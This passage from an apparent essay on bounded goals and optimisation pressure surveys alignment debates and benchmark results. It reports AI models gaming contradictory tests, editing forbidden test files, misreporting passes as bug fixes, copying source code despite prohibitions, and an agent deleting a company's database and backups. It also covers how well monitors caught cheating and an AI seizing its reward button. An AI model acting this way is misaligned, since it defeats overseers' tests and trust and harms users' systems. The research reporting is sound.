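As pressure increases, performance with the open-ended proxy improves and then collapses as the damaging plan takes over. More pressure on the capped proxy only removes the useless plans, and the damaging plan stays as rare among the deliveries as it was at the start. The Outcome Pump behaved the same way when its user made a capped wish.

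This assumes that every delivery plan is certain to succeed. If the considerate plans instead succeed 99% of the time and the damaging one 99.99%, the damaging plan becomes as likely to be chosen as the 500 considerate plans combined when λ reaches about 630, compared with about 6 for the open-ended proxy. The cap lets the designer raise λ about a hundred times higher before this happens, but an exact maximiser, which corresponds to unlimited λ, still chooses the damaging plan.

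Marklund and colleagues mention two common ways to limit optimisation pressure: keeping a system close to an earlier version of itself and stopping its training early. They also suggest that designers keep correcting the proxy while the agent works, since the theorem covers only a reward fixed in advance. They leave open whether the theorem applies to systems that people train, freeze and then deploy, because such systems may not be maximising anything.

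### How hard each agent optimises

Gallow and Tarsney both assume that the agent exactly maximises expected utility. Tarsney calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" and is sceptical of the usual argument for it, that any other kind of agent would accept sure losses and so would not survive optimisation. The catastrophe theorem makes the same assumption and also assumes that the agent knows its environment.

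Turner and Tadepalli find that satisficers and quantilizers, like maximisers, tend to stay on for most goals. Their theorem seems to conflict with Goldilocks' Law, Marklund and colleagues' finding that limiting optimisation can turn a catastrophe into a good result. The results differ because the weaker agents choose from different options. Turner and Tadepalli's agents choose among outcomes, with none favoured in advance, and most of those outcomes involve staying on. The agent in Goldilocks' Law starts from plans that are harmless on the whole. The robot will usually drive away from its owner if it settles for any acceptable place to end the day, but it will usually wait for him if it settles for any acceptable thing a courier might do.

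## Language models, understood requests and behaviour on limited tasks, 2019 to 2026

A robot can settle for "any acceptable thing a courier might do" only if its makers can give it some idea of what couriers do. Earlier learning systems usually lacked any such idea. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions of the front bumper. The vacuum cleaner, which had no way of knowing why people mind damaged furniture, learned to drive backwards.

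GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could continue a piece of writing but did not reliably carry out requests. Developers then built much larger models and trained them further on people's judgements of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what its users meant.

Language models first learn to predict what people write, so they also start from something like a quantilizer's trusted distribution. Further training moves them away from it, and the dispute since 2022 has been partly about how far and in which direction.

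### The fallacy of dumb superintelligence

At the 2023 Munk Debate, a public debate on AI risk, Mitchell discussed an AI that is asked to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans as the source of the emissions. She called this an example of the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", the mistake of imagining a machine that surpasses people in every respect but has no common-sense understanding of why they made a request. Loosemore had apparently coined the phrase by 2012. The reply that a machine can understand a request perfectly and still pursue something else is just as old.

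Mitchell also makes a different argument in her column, which that reply doesn't address. She finds no support in psychology or neuroscience for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from goals. In humans, she argues, intelligence is deeply connected with goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture. She thinks it much more likely that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals through its own upbringing.

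If she is right, nobody can simply hand such a machine the goal of maximising paperclips or the goal of making exactly one million, since both would have to be inserted in the same way. Her argument counts against both the literal genie and the idea of restraining it with a cap, but it leaves open what sort of goals an upbringing would produce.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, defended part of the older view in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023). He thinks early researchers had a good reason to treat an AI's understanding as irrelevant. They thought an AI might improve suddenly and escape before anyone could stop it, so its makers would have to set its goal before it learned anything.

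Herd thinks this reason has weakened, because deep networks have so far improved at a fairly predictable pace. Developers can pause training once a system understands people but is not yet dangerous, and direct its motives at a concept it has already learned. Training on human feedback works roughly this way. A limited number of judgements changes a model's behaviour over a huge range of requests, because the model has already learned the concepts behind them. Developers can also build an agent around a language model and state its goal in an English sentence. Steven Byrnes has a third plan, for brain-like AI, in which developers would get the system to think about a concept such as human flourishing, see which internal units were active, and connect those units to the part that evaluates its plans.

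A goal stated in English can be bounded as easily as open-ended. "Get a quart of milk and then come home" is a bounded goal, and a system that knows what shopping is can fill in the unstated parts. But Herd claims only a loose initial alignment for all three methods, and says that keeping it stable as the system learns and changes is a separate problem. So a system may understand the sentence well at the start, but the sentence may have little effect on what the system does a hundred steps later.

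### What GPT-4 showed about specifying values

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023), Matthew Barnett distinguished two problems: specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to care about what that function favours. He thought MIRI had presented both as hard, and he cited Soares's broom example as evidence, since Mickey's first mistake was to leave things out of the function. Barnett argued that GPT-4 had come close to solving the first problem, and he left the second open.

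Barnett stressed that GPT-4 will assess any outcome described to it, in text that people can read and use, whereas a machine that merely understands human values might lie about them or keep silent. He therefore expected that developers could soon use such a model as an adequate "human value function". He also predicted that near-future AIs would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at similar bounded tasks.

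He suspected that MIRI had expected machines to master language only just before they reached general intelligence, too late for this to help. There is some support for his suspicion. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would have the language abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised someone else's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.

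One participant in the discussion objected that a program that phones a random stranger and asks what is good would be just as short, and nobody thinks that program solves alignment. Others replied that the stranger would lack the context and be far too slow to consult about every decision, while a language model inside the machine would have neither problem.

For small requests, Barnett's argument largely answers premise 6 of the genie argument, that added conditions always leave some harmful action that scores as well as a harmless one. Mickey no longer has to write the conditions himself. If he asks a good language model whether the broom should risk flooding the workshop to gain a tenth of a percentage point, the model will answer no, even though his original request never mentioned floods.

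How much protection this gives depends on how the broom searches. Suppose the model wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If the broom submits ten ordinary plans, one of them harmful, the harmful one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. If the broom searches through a million harmful plans, about 100 will pass. A maximiser will choose one of those if it is even slightly more reliable than the harmless plans, and the model then gives almost no protection.

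Yudkowsky raised a related difficulty in a later exchange. He argued that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because something physical has to deliver the function's verdict. If a person does this by pressing a button, the AI may discover that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, works as well as doing what the person wants. Barnett was more optimistic that people could keep control of the supervision. He argued that judging a plan tends to be easier than producing one, and that people can get help from other AI tools, which have no goals of their own.

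### What Yudkowsky and Bostrom had predicted

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* because people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He pointed out that the essay's central example isn't an AI. The essay is about how much information it takes to describe human values, which affects what people would have to get a superintelligence to want, but not what it could predict or understand.

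The note is accurate about the essay, but it doesn't answer Barnett, who had explicitly denied saying that MIRI expected AIs to misunderstand human values. He claimed that the information Yudkowsky considered so hard to write down is now available in a usable form. When Barnett said this under the essay, Yudkowsky replied that the story illustrates only that crisp physical conditions, such as distance from a building, can't express what a person wants. Barnett accepted that point.

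It is also much narrower than the claim that a wish is safe only if it specifies an entire human morality. The narrower claim gives no reason to distrust a limited request in plain English, provided that the system acts on what the request means.

Part of this disagreement came from two uses of "human values". Barnett meant the judgements people give when asked. MIRI's writers often meant the values people would hold if they knew far more and had reflected far longer, which nobody can get by asking GPT-4. The second standard matters for a machine that will determine humanity's future, but it seems unnecessary for deciding when a cauldron is full enough.

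There was a similar argument over Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. One writer claimed that language models had shown Bostrom was wrong, because AIs will probably understand what people mean by a goal before becoming superintelligent. A critic answered that Bostrom had never denied this. In Bostrom's example of making people happy, he wrote that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant" and would pursue the goal regardless.

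The writer replied that the important thing is when the AI gains understanding. Bostrom had observed that programming languages have no term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it, ultimately in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. In his story, the AI comes to understand happiness properly only after it has its faulty goal. A trained network can now provide a good representation of happiness much earlier, and its makers could use that representation to specify the goal. The critic thought this was a claim about whether people could still correct the machine, which the original sentence hadn't mentioned.

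The critic is right about the text, in which Bostrom did not predict a superintelligence that misunderstands people. But he did expect programmers to have no good way of expressing such concepts when they chose the goal, and he now looks too pessimistic about that. The writer didn't think the rest would be easy, and warned that naive training on these representations would still give bad results.

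This has little bearing on Bostrom's example of the million paperclips. His programmers could have defined a paperclip well enough in 2014. The machine kept counting to raise its probability of success, and a better representation of happiness wouldn't have stopped it. A good representation of what people mean by a finished job might have, if the machine's goal had referred to it.

### Goals that training may not install

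Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies much less on badly worded goals. Its argument begins with how developers make modern AI systems. They adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves well in training, rather than writing a goal into it, and many different motives could produce that behaviour. The book compares this with natural selection, which favoured whatever helped human ancestors survive and reproduce. One result was a taste for sweet food, which was a good source of energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy.

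In this version, the machine may never acquire the stated goal, so unlike a genie, it might satisfy neither the wording of the request nor the intention behind it.

So writing a cap into the training score isn't enough to give a machine a capped goal. Suppose developers train a delivery robot with a score that gives no credit for parcels after the first. If every training run contains only one parcel, a robot whose goal is to deliver one parcel behaves the same as a robot whose goal is to deliver as many as possible, so training can't favour either goal. If one run in a hundred contains a second parcel, meant for another courier, and taking it lowers the score, training does work against the goal of delivering as many as possible. Even then, the robot might learn to leave such parcels alone only in places that resemble the training runs.

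Commenters on Barnett's post had already disagreed about whether training could instil such a limit. A defender of MIRI's position said the concepts people would most want an AI to value were "low impact" and "soft optimization", but argued that these "aren't in the training set because humans do not have those values". Another commenter replied that they must be, since people write about them.

Both comments leave out the evidence in everyday human writing. Few people have a theory of soft optimisation, but nearly everyone stops checking the front door after the second try, and books and letters describe many people who finish a job and go home. A model trained on such writing has many examples from which to learn when to stop. It is harder to say whether later training preserves that habit, particularly if developers reward a model for persisting until it passes a test.

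Another participant suggested asking how much extra information it takes, once a system has a good model of the world, to pick out the intended goal, compared with other goals that would do equally well in training. "Do the job and stop" and "do as much of the job as possible" might both need very little.

Critics of the book object to its comparison with evolution. Natural selection had no foresight, no way to inspect a brain, and no way to correct the taste for sugar before people invented sucralose. Developers can test a system in situations they choose, including ones that encourage it to exceed a limit, and retrain it if it does. They can also examine its internal workings. A commenter on Barnett's post had made this objection in 2023, arguing that developers can read and change every number in a network. Another replied that access to the numbers is not the same as understanding them.

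Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, and must then hope that the lessons apply to one that could. A commenter on Barnett's post raised a more moderate worry, granting that current models do care about people's preferences but asking whether this would survive much stronger optimisation. The critics are more convincing about a delivery robot or a coding assistant, because people can observe a failure to stop and train against it. If a machine had a decisive strategic advantage, people might not get the chance to correct even one failure. A single open-ended motive among a hundred modest ones would also be enough to bring back the incentive to gather resources.

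### Keeping a quantity near its target

Several recent experiments gave language models limited tasks. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) is the most direct test of a stated bound. It gave simple simulated tasks to two small models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, with ten runs of 100 steps for each.

In one task, the model had to keep a single quantity close to a target. The quantity drifted up or down by a few units at each step. The model could raise it by consuming a resource, but could only wait if the quantity was too high. Both models largely succeeded and had no trouble waiting when no action was needed.

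Some runs with two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, went badly wrong. In one, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then kept raising the second until it was 227 too high. In another, it increased its consumption of one quantity by five units at almost every step, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99, and that quantity ended 10,978 above its target.

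Another task rewarded two quantities with no upper limit, but each additional unit earned less credit than the last, so balancing the two scored best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon pursued only the first quantity and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the second. An explicit hint about balance improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

In these runs, the models understood the bound, respected it for a while and then drifted away from it. Herd's English sentence might have the same weakness. The runs do not show literalism, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose designed the tasks so that a model could not game them without losing reward. A literal-minded maximiser would therefore have stayed at 100. The runs also do not show the kind of excess effort that Bostrom described, because the extra consumption did not make success any more certain.

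Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. The models may have been imitating their own recent actions. The sequence 15, 20, 25, 30 is easy to continue, and a system trained to predict text might do so regardless of its instructions. Alternatively, the models may fall back on a general habit of maximising. Of these two explanations, only the second would make the resemblance to a runaway optimiser more than superficial. The experiment doesn't show which is correct. It also provides no overall failure rates, and some runs succeeded throughout, so the worst run may not be typical.

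### Tests that no honest program can pass

Passing a fixed set of tests is a bounded goal, because no result is better than passing all of them. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) takes programming tasks from established collections and changes their tests to contradict the written specification. A program that follows the specification fails these tests, so a model can pass only by exploiting them.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on real software projects, but on 2.9% of those based on short programming puzzles. Some models changed the tests. Others redefined what it means for two values to be equal, or made the program record earlier calls so that it could return different results for the same input. Language models acting as monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles, but 42 to 65% on the larger projects.

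*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (October 2026) compares what models endorse with what they do. In the first part, each model responded to 200 written dilemmas in which it could recommend a shortcut. In the second, each model made 120 attempts at coding tasks with a contradictory test. GPT-5.6, a later OpenAI model, endorsed no shortcuts in the dilemmas but cheated in 86% of its coding attempts.

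GPT-5.6 rewrote its own solution until the bad test passed, for example by dropping a rule that the specification required, and then reported that all five tests passed. It never altered the test file. Alibaba's Qwen edited the test file in 18 attempts, although the instructions forbade it, and described one such edit as a bug fix. Across three models, only 72 of the 264 cheating attempts (27%) included a clear explanation of the conflict for the user.

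Both studies show literalism about the tests, but not excess effort. The models had no reason to continue once the tests passed, and neither study reports that they did. The 2026 result also bears on Mitchell's argument, because GPT-5.6 could recognise an improper shortcut in a moral dilemma but still took one in a coding task. The older view predicted this, though the model might have treated the coding conflict as a different kind of problem from the moral dilemma.

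A more charitable reading is that the specification and the tests were equally part of the request and contradicted each other, so a model had to violate one. A programmer in that position might reasonably trust the tests, but would be expected to mention the conflict. In nearly three-quarters of the cheating attempts, the models gave no clear account of it.

The impossible tasks resemble the burning building when no rescuer is on the way. A model can't succeed at them honestly, so any success has to come some other way, and a cap on the number of tests provides no protection. A model that cheats on 86% of such tasks might cheat very rarely when an honest solution is available. These experiments therefore support the limited conclusion that a capped goal can still produce literalism when ordinary means can't achieve it.

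### Broken rules, early stopping and incidents in use

*ProgramBench* (May 2026) asked models to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The tasks were very hard. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model on this measure, passed at least 95% of the tests in only 3.0% of tasks. In one version, the models had internet access and were explicitly told not to cheat. A panel of nine language models flagged cheating by majority vote in 20 to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models. Most of this was looking up the original source code.

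Copying an answer when the instructions forbid it counts against the hope of many designers of bounded tasks that a model will keep to a limit because the instructions state it. The copying is not literalism in the genie's sense, because a genie would have obeyed a prohibition that was part of the wish. It is not excess effort either, since copying an answer takes less work than writing one.

*InferenceBench* (July 2026) records almost the opposite of Bostrom's tireless machine. It tests AI agents on making a language model run more efficiently, where there is always room for improvement until time runs out. One of the main failures was settling on a solution too early. One agent had a working server, a valid measure of its performance and plenty of time left. It tried a restart, ran out of memory, and produced no new experiments after that.

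An expected utility maximiser would have kept trying, because another experiment could only have helped. The agent stopped early, which shows neither literalism nor excess effort, and is evidence that premise 3, the exhaustive search for the best action, did not hold for that agent. This is not very reassuring, because the same study also found reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the intended work, so agents that give up easily can still exploit a test.

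Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Schneier and Raghavan describe an agent that ran into a problem during a routine company task in April 2026 and deleted the company's database and all its backups. They regard such agents as genies and propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what a person meant. They think AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context of a request.

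GPT-5.6's answers to the 200 dilemmas cast doubt on that explanation as a general one, because a model can apparently know the unstated rule and still break it. The deleted database is consistent with literalism if the agent treated everything except its task as expendable, but it is equally consistent with an ordinary mistake. Either way, the harm was far out of proportion to the task, unlike in the gym class example. An agent with no reason to seek power can still do serious damage on a small job if its owner has already given it the power to do so.

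Accounts differ on the motive in another incident. Schneier and Raghavan write that an OpenAI model went far beyond the scope of a hacking test in July 2026 to steal the answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that the agents involved seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scorer worked. On the first account, this is ordinary cheating, like the copying in *ProgramBench*. On METR's account, it is the closest of these cases to excess effort on a bounded task, since learning how a test is scored can make a pass more certain. But the agents might also have sought that knowledge because training had made them interested in scores generally. That motive would extend beyond one evaluation, so capping the evaluation's score would not remove it.
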